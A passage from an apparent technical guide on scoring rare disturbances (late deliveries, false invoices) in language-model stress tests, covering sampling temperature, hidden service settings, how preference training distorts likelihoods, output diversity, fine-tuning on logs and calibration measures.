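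Where temperature does have an effect, that effect may be unwanted. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that on a rating scale, a higher temperature pulls the average answer towards the middle. For example, if the probabilities of the answers 1 to 5 are 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30, raising the temperature to $T = 2$ makes the simulated people disagree more, but it also lowers their average answer from 4.04 to 3.72.

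In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) tested whether personas reproduce the correlations between people's answers to different questionnaires. They gave each persona a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had it complete another. Raising the temperature 0.4 above each model's default increased the average error in the correlations from 0.406 to 0.473 for Gemma 4, from 0.254 to 0.363 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.228 to 0.314 for Qwen 3.8. The temperature test covered only six pairs of questionnaires, with 40 people each, but the error rose with each increase in temperature in all three models.

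Better information about the person increased variety more. On one questionnaire, Llama 3.1 personas without any background had an entropy of 1.24 bits per question, against 2.20 bits for real people. Entropy here measures how evenly the answers spread over the five options, with a maximum of 2.32 bits. Adding real answers to a personality questionnaire raised the personas' entropy to 2.01 bits at the same temperature. A tester who wants more varied sales managers in the packaging market should therefore start with better data about sales managers.

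### Generating at one temperature and scoring at another

The generating model can run at any temperature because it only proposes candidates. High temperatures produce more variety but more unusable text. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used 0.9 for simulated survey respondents as a compromise between answers that were too uniform and answers that were invalid. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests sampling a persona's general features with high diversity and its specific features with less, so that each persona stays coherent.

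The tester then scores every candidate at $T = 1$, whatever temperature produced it. These scores are enough to find the most likely failure. But to estimate how often something happens by counting samples, the tester again needs an importance weight for each sample, which is its probability under the scoring settings divided by its probability under the generating settings. If the table of first words described a human seller, 7.4 per cent of messages sampled at $T = 2$ would begin with "Cancelled". Each would get a weight of $0.01/0.074$, or about 0.135, which brings the estimate back to 1 per cent.

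The weights become unreliable for long messages because each message's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. Suppose a message consists of 40 independent choices, each with the same three probabilities as the first word. Ten thousand messages sampled at $T = 2$ would then give estimates about as precise as those from ten unweighted messages, while the same number sampled at $T = 1.2$ would match about 5,000. A tester can keep most of the benefit of a high temperature by using it only for the few tokens that name the event and generating the rest at $T = 1$.

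Weights also cannot correct for texts that the generating model never produces, so that model should sample without truncation. To study completions with extreme log-probabilities, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* applies tempering to whole texts instead of single tokens, sampling from $P(w)\,e^{-\lambda \log P(w)} = P(w)^{1-\lambda}$. Combining samples from several values of $\lambda$ let the researchers estimate probabilities far below those that 4.2 million ordinary samples could reach.

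Their results also show that scores at $T = 1$ can be misleading. Some of the rare completions repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave them high probability even though no person would write them. Once a repetition has started, each further repeat lowers the probability very little. A search that rewards likelihood can therefore favor such completions, so the tester should count repeated tokens in each candidate and discard the candidates with the most repetition.

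### Text from a simulated agent

The tester should score the seller's agent at the settings it will run with. If it runs at $T = 0.5$, it cancels an order with probability 0.00012. Scoring at $T = 1$ would make the cancellation look 82 times as likely, an error of 4.4 nats from a single word. If the agent runs with top-p sampling, the excluded tokens are impossible, so minus infinity is their correct score. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a tool for bounding the probabilities of a model's outputs, and similarly treats the decoding settings as part of the distribution that the tool checks.

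At a temperature of zero, an agent always picks its most likely token, so each notice has probability one or zero given the prompt. The search can then vary only what happens before the notice, such as the delay.

The log-probabilities that software returns may not match these settings. The *V1 Guide* for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, explains that by default vLLM computes log-probabilities before applying temperature or penalties, so a tester who samples at $T = 0.5$ still receives scores for $T = 1$. Those scores are right for a surrogate, but an agent needs the adjusted values, which can be selected with the `--logprobs-mode` setting.

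The tester cannot convert one into the other from the chosen token's probability alone, because the normaliser $Z_i$ depends on all the other tokens. A list of the most likely tokens may be enough at low temperatures. In the earlier example, the 50 unlikely continuations after A make up 2 per cent of the normaliser at $T = 0.5$ and 88 per cent at $T = 2$.

### Agents that reason before they write

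With a reasoning model, the temperature affects the hidden reasoning as well as the message. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) stresses that the message's probability summed over possible passages of reasoning differs from its probability when the model skips the reasoning. Switching the reasoning off makes scoring simpler, but the score then describes a different agent from the one that generated the message.

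To estimate this sum from sampled passages, the tester must sample them at the agent's own settings and average the notice's probabilities, not its log-probabilities. Suppose the notice has probability $10^{-6}$ after one of four sampled passages and $10^{-12}$ after each of the other three. The average probability is $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, or −15.2 nats. Averaging the log-probabilities would give −24.2, an error of 9 nats. A few passages can dominate the estimate, as one does here, so four would be too few in practice.

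Tempering a reasoning model's answers raises the same problem as tempering events that can be worded in many ways. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) adds up an answer's probability over different passages of reasoning before raising the total to a power. An answer that many passages support can therefore be the most probable even if no single passage is very likely. Tempering the reasoning and the answer together could instead favour an answer that depends on one likely passage.

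### Services that fix or hide the temperature

Many commercial services no longer give the tester these choices. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from their requests unless they switch reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow reasoning to be switched off. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The model also reasons by default and omits the reasoning text from its responses unless the developer asks for summaries.

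Under DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the service accepts a temperature setting but ignores it without returning an error. For one model, it also fixes top-p at 0.95 when the agent can use tools, which introduces truncation that the tester did not request. In 2025, DeepSeek ran its V3-0324 model at a temperature of 0.3 whenever a developer requested 1.0. Given the probabilities in the table of first words, a tester who assumed the model ran at 1.0 would have overestimated the chance of a cancellation by a factor of about 33,000.

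Hidden settings can sometimes be inferred from samples. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, developed ways to detect top-k and top-p sampling from a system's output alone. If the model's weights are public, the tester can also estimate the temperature. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities of two tokens at $T = 1$, computed on the tester's own machine, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be how often the service returns them after the same prompt. Then

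$$T \approx \frac{\log(P_1/P_2)}{\log(n_1/n_2)}.$$

If "Confirmed" and "Delayed" have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09 at temperature 1 but appear 9,900 and 99 times in the samples, the sampling temperature is about $\log 10/\log 100 = 0.5$. If a token should have appeared hundreds of times but never did, that is a sign of truncation.

When the real agent runs on such a service, the tester can sample messages and count how often each meaning appears, instead of computing likelihoods. The samples already come from the right settings, even if the tester does not know them. But when the model is a surrogate for people, these counts would reflect whatever temperature and truncation the service applies. The tester can still use the service to write candidate messages, but should score them at $T = 1$ with a model whose weights are available.

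## Choosing between a base model and a fine-tuned one

The right model for scoring a simulated agent's message is the agent's own, with all its post-training. When the text represents people or events, the tester can choose between a base model, a post-trained assistant and a model fine-tuned on text from the setting. Kauf and colleagues found that instruction tuning had little effect on how well models ranked plausible sentences above implausible ones in most cases. But the search also needs roughly correct differences between log-probabilities, and post-training can change those by many nats.

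### What a reward does to a likelihood

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes answers with a high predicted reward more probable. A penalty keeps the result close to the reference model, which is the version that this training starts from. For a prompt $c$, training tries to find the distribution $P$ that maximises

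$$\sum_w P(w \mid c)\, r(w) \;-\; \beta \sum_w P(w \mid c) \log \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P_0(w \mid c)},$$

where $r(w)$ is the reward for text $w$ and $P_0$ is the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A short proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative for each text to zero gives

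$$r(w) - \beta\left(\log \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P_0(w \mid c)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

and solving for the log-probability gives

$$\log P^*(w \mid c) = \log P_0(w \mid c) + \frac{r(w)}{\beta} - \log Z(c), \qquad Z(c) = \sum_u P_0(u \mid c)\, e^{r(u)/\beta}.$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In a stress test, a score based on the fine-tuned model's likelihood therefore mixes a text's plausibility with people's approval of it.

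Suppose that under the reference model a threatening false invoice is ten times as likely as a polite one, and that its reward is 0.5 lower because raters dislike threats. Fine-tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the threatening invoice's log-probability by $0.5/0.1 = 5$ nats relative to the polite one, a factor of about 148. The threatening invoice is then about 15 times less likely than the polite one, although the way fraudsters write has not changed. The size of this shift depends heavily on $\beta$.

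| $\beta$ | Nats lost | Probability of the threat relative to the polite invoice |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.067 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.00045 |

Small reward differences can matter too. In the first example of this kind, sequence A led sequence B by only 0.90 nats, so at $\beta = 0.1$ a reward difference of 0.09 favoring B would eliminate that lead.

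These errors are mostly in the same direction. Raters tend to mark down threats, insults, confused requests and fraud when an assistant writes them, and these are the messages testers most want to try on the buyers. A search that uses an assistant's likelihoods will therefore tend to underestimate how likely failures are when hostile or careless people cause them, and overestimate how likely they are when they begin with a courteous, well-formed email.

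The constant $\log Z(c)$ adds a further distortion. It cancels when the tester compares two messages in the same state, but not when the tester compares sequences that pass through different states. Suppose that in one state an angry message and a polite one each have probability 0.5 under the reference model. With the same reward gap and $\beta = 0.1$, fine-tuning reduces the angry message's probability to 0.0067, which lowers its log-probability by 4.3 nats. In another state, every plausible message is equally angry, so the rewards are equal and no probability changes. Fine-tuning therefore penalizes anger only where a politer alternative exists. Over a sequence of four angry messages, the difference between the two kinds of state would be 17 nats.

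A tester who knew the reward and $\beta$ could subtract $r(w)/\beta$ from the tuned model's log-probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses reweighting to remove a similar exponential factor, but this is possible only because the researchers chose that factor. Developers of assistants rarely publish their reward or $\beta$. If both the reference model and the tuned model are public, however, the tester can subtract the reference model's log-probability for a text from the tuned model's. The difference directly estimates $r(w)/\beta - \log Z(c)$ and shows which disturbances the training made less likely.

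### Where real training departs from the formula

The 5 nats in the example apply to a model that has reached the optimum, which real training only approaches. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many widely used algorithms optimise substitutes for this objective. Korbak and colleagues add that the model may be unable to produce the optimal distribution with any setting of its weights. They also concede that their account does not explain why the average reward in experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the error better than its size.

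It also covers only one stage of training. The reference model has often gone through supervised fine-tuning already, so $P_0$ may not be the base model. The developer computed rewards for an assistant's answers to training prompts, so how far the same preferences affect the next entry in an order log depends on how the training generalises.

Many developers also train on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The same formula applies, but with different consequences. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two texts with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference model. If the threat and the polite invoice both pass the check, the threat stays ten times as likely as the invoice. Such training would distort tone less than preference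 training does, but it would still reduce the probability of mistakes that real customers make.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal model then puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or shares it among texts that tie. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analysed planning tasks and found that diversity keeps falling without the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this loss of diversity to the objective itself, as well as to the usual causes, weak regularisation and too little exploration. How close a real model gets to the optimum Korbak and colleagues describe depends on when training stops.

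### Why raters' taste sharpens the distribution

Preference training can narrow a model's output even among texts that are equally good, because people prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, each pair responding to the same prompt and rated equally correct. The answer with the higher per-token log-probability under a base model tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They modelled the reward as

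$$r(w) = r_{\text{true}}(w) + \alpha \log P_0(w \mid c),$$

leaving out a noise term, and estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$P^*(w \mid c) \;\propto\; P_0(w \mid c)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(w)/\beta}.$$

Among texts with the same true reward, this is the same whole-text tempering as in power sampling, but training has built it into the weights. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 1.5, so a gap of 10 nats between two equally good messages becomes 15. The ranking of these messages by likelihood stays the same, but the ranking of events may change. At an exponent of 3, the late delivery with 1,000 wordings would lose its hundredfold lead over the outage with one.

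The measured values of $\alpha$ cannot be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to per-token averages and one dataset's rating scale, whereas the exponent requires whole-text log-probabilities and a developer's own reward scale. Their result is good evidence that the bias exists, but it does not show how strongly the bias sharpens any particular assistant's output distribution.

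### How much narrower post-trained models are

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. The researchers asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each model. The base models came closest to an even spread. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's instruction-tuned version gave it most of the time. The post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers.

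This experiment shows that post-training can turn a mild preference into a dominant one, since 7 was the most common answer from the base models too. It doesn't show that base models imitate people better, because people also favour 7. Post-training also strengthened the model's preferences in a hiding game against an opponent that could read its probabilities. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped detection in 75.5 per cent of rounds and Meta's tuned version in 31.0 per cent, while a player choosing each hiding place with equal probability would have escaped in about 86 per cent.

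*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between. Post-training cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. A threefold cut at each of 40 tokens reduces the effective number of different messages by a factor of about $10^{19}$, or 44 nats. The paper also found that the number falls similarly for a base model once its text begins with a short assistant-style phrase such as "Sure". A tester who scores with a base model should therefore keep such phrases out of the scoring prompt.

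In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage of post-training that causes the loss. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learned from worked reasoning by two other models, and the Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

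| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The reinforcement learning stage used no KL penalty, yet of all the stages it had the smallest effect on Instruct's diversity, and it restored a little of the diversity Think had lost. So unpenalised training caused little of the collapse that theory predicts. Most of Think's loss came from imitating a narrow set of examples, which the reward formula does not cover. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, but six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93 per cent of its diversity on average.

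The post-trained models expressed fewer different ideas but still varied their wording, so a tester could easily miss that the generated messages describe only a few kinds of event. Sorting the messages into event classes would reveal this.

Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. On a set of programming tasks, only 38 per cent of the loss was among correct solutions. Losing errors improves an assistant, but a disturbance model has to include them because sellers misquote prices and customers mistype order numbers.

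Post-trained models can give less varied answers than people do, or more varied ones, depending on the model and the task. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same survey question match. In three of four instruction-tuned models, the typical rate was 1.6 to 2.9 times the rate for people from the same demographic group, and the fourth was close to the human rate. On programming problems, two of the four wrote more varied solutions than people did. A tester therefore can't correct every post-trained model with the same adjustment, such as raising the temperature.

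### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, recovers some of the lost variety by changing the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a direct request and recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, with larger models gaining more.

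One of the paper's experiments used a model to simulate a person, as a stress test might. The model played someone whom another model was trying to persuade to give to charity, and the researchers compared the donations with those in real conversations. Verbalized sampling brought the amounts closer to the human ones. With it, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on real conversations from the same source.

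In a stress test, the method suits the model that generates the messages. Asking it for five supplier messages with probabilities below 0.01 could produce candidates that an ordinary request would almost never return. The scoring model still needs its own neutral prompt, and the stated probabilities need to be checked against observed frequencies before they are used in a score.

### Fine-tuning on logs and transcripts

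A tester can also fine-tune a model on text from the setting where the system will be used. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of $-\log P(w \mid c)$ over the examples, with no reward term. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this objective penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything in the examples, which encourages it to cover all the common kinds of text. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the optimum is the distribution the examples came from. If the examples are a year of messages to packaging buyers, that distribution is close to what the tester wants. The same property explains why Think lost diversity, since its examples came from only two models.

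Skobelev and colleagues tested how much data this takes by fine-tuning four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large social surveys. Once a model had seen more than about 3,000 answers, its typical rate of matching answers stayed within 10 per cent of the human rate on all three surveys. Training on fewer answers sometimes moved the rate further from the human one. One model started near the human rate but rose to 2.22 times that rate on the US General Social Survey before it recovered. All four models were instruction-tuned, so enough data can correct post-trained models too. But survey answers come from a short list of options, and free-form messages will probably need more examples.

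Rare events also have little effect on a matching rate. The rate is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, so an answer with probability 0.001 contributes one millionth. The training loss is similarly insensitive. If an event has a true probability of 0.001 and the model gives it 0.0001, the average loss rises by only 0.0014 nats per example, and 3,000 examples would contain the event about three times. A fine-tuned model can therefore reproduce how sellers write and what they usually do but still give a rare event a badly wrong probability. The rates of rare events should still come from counts over as long a period as the company's records allow.

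The training examples should include quiet days and have the same format as the scoring prompt, with the state first and the next message or log entry after it. A tester should also find out what the logs omit. If a spam filter deletes most false invoices before anyone records them, a model fine-tuned on the inbox will learn that they are rare, which is wrong for buyers without one.

### Why incident reports mislead

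Incident reports describe failures in detail but leave out the days on which nothing went wrong, so adding them to the training data can make failures look too common. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 logged messages are false invoices, a rate of 0.1 per cent. The tester adds 2,000 messages from incident reports, of which 1,000 are false invoices, and the rate rises to 1,010 in 12,000, or 8.4 per cent. A model that learned this combined file perfectly would overestimate the probability of a false invoice by a factor of 84, an error of 4.4 nats in log-probability.

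Reports also select among disturbances of the same kind. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that disturbance $x$ leads to a failure. If every failure produces a report and nothing else does, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log P(x \mid \text{report}) = \log p(x) + \log f(x) - \log P_{\text{fail}}.$$

This has the same form as the formula for reward training, with $\log f(x)$ in place of $r(w)/\beta$. Suppose false invoices for £4,900 and £5,100 are equally common, but buyers pay 20 per cent of the £4,900 invoices and only 1 per cent of the £5,100 ones, which need approval. The reports will then contain 20 times as many £4,900 invoices. The search already keeps only sequences that end in failure, so a score learned from reports would double-count a disturbance's tendency to cause failure.

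The tester can still use reports to model the wording of an event once it has happened, and take the event's rate from ordinary records. The tester can also label each training example as a log entry or a report, and score candidates under the log label. But the false invoices in the reports will mostly be ones that fooled someone, so the model will still underestimate the likelihood of clumsy ones.

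### What a tester can get in late 2026

Scoring a disturbance requires the log-probability of a text that the scoring model did not write. Kauf and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers had begun to restrict access to log-probabilities, and some of OpenAI's GPT-6 models now return none. If a service returns log-probabilities only for the tokens its model generates, they are of little use for scoring. The models behind these services are also normally post-trained, so a tester will usually need a model with downloadable weights.

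Several families of base models are available in this form, including those used by the studies in this section: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, GLM 4.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is particularly useful for checking the effect of post-training, because a tester can score the same disturbances with the checkpoint from each stage and see where the scores change. Hardware limits the choice more than licences do. West and Potts ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama models on four workstation graphics cards by storing the weights at reduced precision, while an 8-billion-parameter model can run on one card.

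On some measures, a small model loses little. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested how reliably models rank acceptable next tokens above unacceptable ones. Across nine sizes and three families, larger models did only modestly better, and every model's low-probability tail mixed acceptable and unacceptable tokens. In the random-number experiment, the 70-billion-parameter models were further from an even spread than the 8-billion-parameter ones. In the Pythia models, related words inflated the scores of impossible events regardless of model size.

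None of these experiments tested long threads or specialist knowledge, where a small model is more likely to fall short. It may miss that a message contradicts one sent 30 messages earlier, or that a cardboard shortage makes several sellers withdraw their quotes at once. An error of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over a 40-token message. If every message of that length has the same error, the ranking does not change, but the errors will probably be larger for messages that depend on the thread's history.

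A tester can measure this by scoring a few hundred disturbances with a small and a large base model and checking where their scores differ most. If the large model is too slow for the whole search, the tester can search with the small one and use the large one to re-score the best candidates at the end. The tester should then keep more candidates than the small model's ranking alone would justify, because re-scoring can't recover a failure the small model ranked too low to keep.

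## Measuring calibration and correcting it with observed frequencies

Even a well-chosen scoring model can assign events the wrong probabilities, and re-scoring with a larger model will not reveal an error that both models share. To find such errors, the tester has to compare the model's probabilities with counts of real events.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, among orders that it gives a 20 per cent chance of arriving late, about 20 per cent should arrive late. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ forecasts into bins by their stated probability and averages the gaps between stated and observed values, with larger bins counting for more:

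$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{observed}_m - \text{stated}_m\,\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of forecasts in bin $m$. In this invented example, a model has forecast whether each of 1,000 orders will be late.

| Stated probability | Orders | Average stated | Share late | Gap | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 700 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
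| Above 0.5 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The ECE is $0.7 \times 0.03 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.071$. But a search depends on ratios between probabilities, and the bin with the smallest gap has the largest error as a ratio. This mismatch is worse for rarer events. If a model gives a probability of 0.001 to events that happen one time in a million, its log-probabilities are 6.9 nats too high, yet the ECE rises by less than 0.001. A tester should therefore also report the error in nats, with narrow bins for low probabilities.

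A model with a low ECE can still be useless. In the example, 87 of the 1,000 orders were late, so a model that gave every order a probability of 0.087 would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing between any of the orders. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), penalises a model for failing to distinguish between them. Errors in different states can also cancel out in the ECE. Suppose a model always gives lateness a probability of 0.1, while the true rate is 0.02 in half the weeks and 0.18 in the other half, when hauliers are on strike. The model is calibrated over the whole year, but its forecasts are too high in normal weeks and too low in strike weeks.

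Most published results on calibration concern question answering, where a model does well if its confidence matches how often it is right. Giving each face of a die a probability of one sixth is a different ability, because the uncertainty is in the die and not in the model's knowledge. A stress test requires a third ability, which is to produce late deliveries and false invoices in the same proportions as buyers encounter them. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

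### Answers to questions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the base model's probabilities for its answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. Post-training made the match significantly worse.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. It also tests the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a text into user and assistant messages. The table gives the ECE over all four answer options.

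| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but less calibrated. It added 0.131 to the ECE on average, while the template added 0.027. On average, the models were also 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it, depending on how the researchers asked. A tester who asks a model how probable an event is should therefore put the event in the user's message, even if the same model wrote it.

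Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 70 per cent probability to answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time. It could lower its training loss by shifting some probability to other answers whenever it is 70 per cent confident. They argue that training on text leaves few such simple improvements to make, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give.

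The results, from more than 650 experiments, mostly fit this account. Base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When they reasoned step by step about mathematics, they could not predict their answers in advance and became underconfident. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning on example answers harmed calibration only a little, but further training on preferred and rejected answers harmed it a lot. This agrees with the earlier derivation, in which a reward shifts log-probabilities away from those of the training text.

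Fine-tuning on a company's logs uses the same loss as training on text, so it should also tend to produce calibrated probabilities. But these experiments test calibration only on the model's most likely answer, which in an order log is nearly always a routine entry.

Further training can also improve a model's calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-4B to 0.034, although the model's original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Developers have little reason to do this routinely. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

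### Coins, dice and cards

Games of chance test calibration more cleanly because the correct probabilities are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Roll a six-sided die", sampled five responses to each, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer it gave. They then repeated the test with a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added to the prompts. The results below are from this second test.

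| Prompt | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.978 |
| Six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Roulette pocket | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Book of the Bible | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Country hit by a dart | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
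| Month and day | 0.0027 | 0.028 | 0.6 |

Every probability is too high. Both models gave "heads" for every coin prompt and "4" for every die prompt, with or without the word "fair", although both could give the correct odds in their explanations.

GPT-4.1's results for the bingo ball and the date are poor for a stress test, although Toney-Wails and Wails call them nearly perfect because they are off by only 0.03 and 0.02. The date's probability is about ten times too high, which is a larger error in nats than the one for the die.

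The experiment is limited evidence about disturbance models because both models tested are post-trained and the prompts asked for a single result, which can lead a model to favor one answer. A base model continuing a log of dice rolls might do better. Still, stating the odds in the text does not seem to be enough to make a model's probabilities match them. Toney-Wails and Wails describe an earlier study by Lovering and colleagues, who gave several families of models problems such as drawing from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles. The models' probabilities for "red" and "blue" did not match the proportions in the bag.

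The sampling rule can also bias a simulated coin. In an example from *Heads or Tails* (2025), a model with a slight preference for heads answers "heads" every time at temperature zero. Reasoning about the odds doesn't reliably help either. In a log published in *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Llama 3.1 had to return 1 with probability 0.75. It proposed tossing three fair coins and returning 0 only if all three came up heads, which would return 1 with probability 0.875. When the odds are known, a simulator should use an ordinary random-number generator and give the language model the result to write about.

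### Personas compared with populations

The most direct evidence about generated scenarios comes from personas, because official statistics record how common different kinds of people are. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations and compared them with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

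The models mostly wrote the same kind of person. In the typical occupation, the share of workers given the same gender was 100 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99 per cent for GPT-4 and 89 per cent for Gemini 2.5. On average, the models under-represented white workers by 31 percentage points and black workers by 9, and over-represented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Gemini's overall racial variety was close to that of the real workforce, but 99.9 per cent of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

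Some errors reverse the real majority instead of exaggerating it. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the invented workers had the gender that is actually in the minority. Women make up 23 per cent of US chefs, but 59 to 100 per cent of the invented chefs, depending on the model. Sharpening a distribution would not reverse its majority, so a correction that only flattens the distribution cannot remove these errors.

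The choice of model also matters a great deal. In *The Personality Trap*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote personas from the same 826 questionnaires. Women made up 91 per cent of GPT-3.5's personas and 26 per cent of GPT-4o's. Nearly all of GPT-4o's personas (99 per cent) were white.

These studies measure only who appears in generated text, so the tester has to consult the company's own records to find out how well a model's likelihoods match the frequency of late deliveries, false invoices or withdrawn quotes.

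### Rescaling with one temperature

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. The tester takes past states from the records and notes which event class followed each one. For each state, the tester computes the model's probability $p_k$ for every class $k$ by adding the probabilities of all the class's wordings. The corrected probability $q_k$ is $p_k^{1/T}$ divided by the sum of these powers over all classes, where $T$ is the temperature, as in token sampling.

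The tester chooses the $T$ that maximizes the average log-probability of the observed events, then checks the result on later records. This temperature applies to whole event classes, so it avoids the reordering that per-token temperature causes.

With two classes, setting the temperature to $T = 2$ replaces the odds with their square root. Suppose a model gives lateness a probability of 0.001 for orders that are late 3 per cent of the time. Setting $T = 2$ raises 0.001 to 0.031, which is close to the observed rate. But the same setting lowers 0.9 to 0.75, which introduces an error if those orders are late 90 per cent of the time. Every temperature leaves 0.5 unchanged, so none can correct a model that gives a probability of 0.5 to something that happens one time in 200.

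Platt scaling adds a second number, $b$, that can move all the probabilities up or down:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

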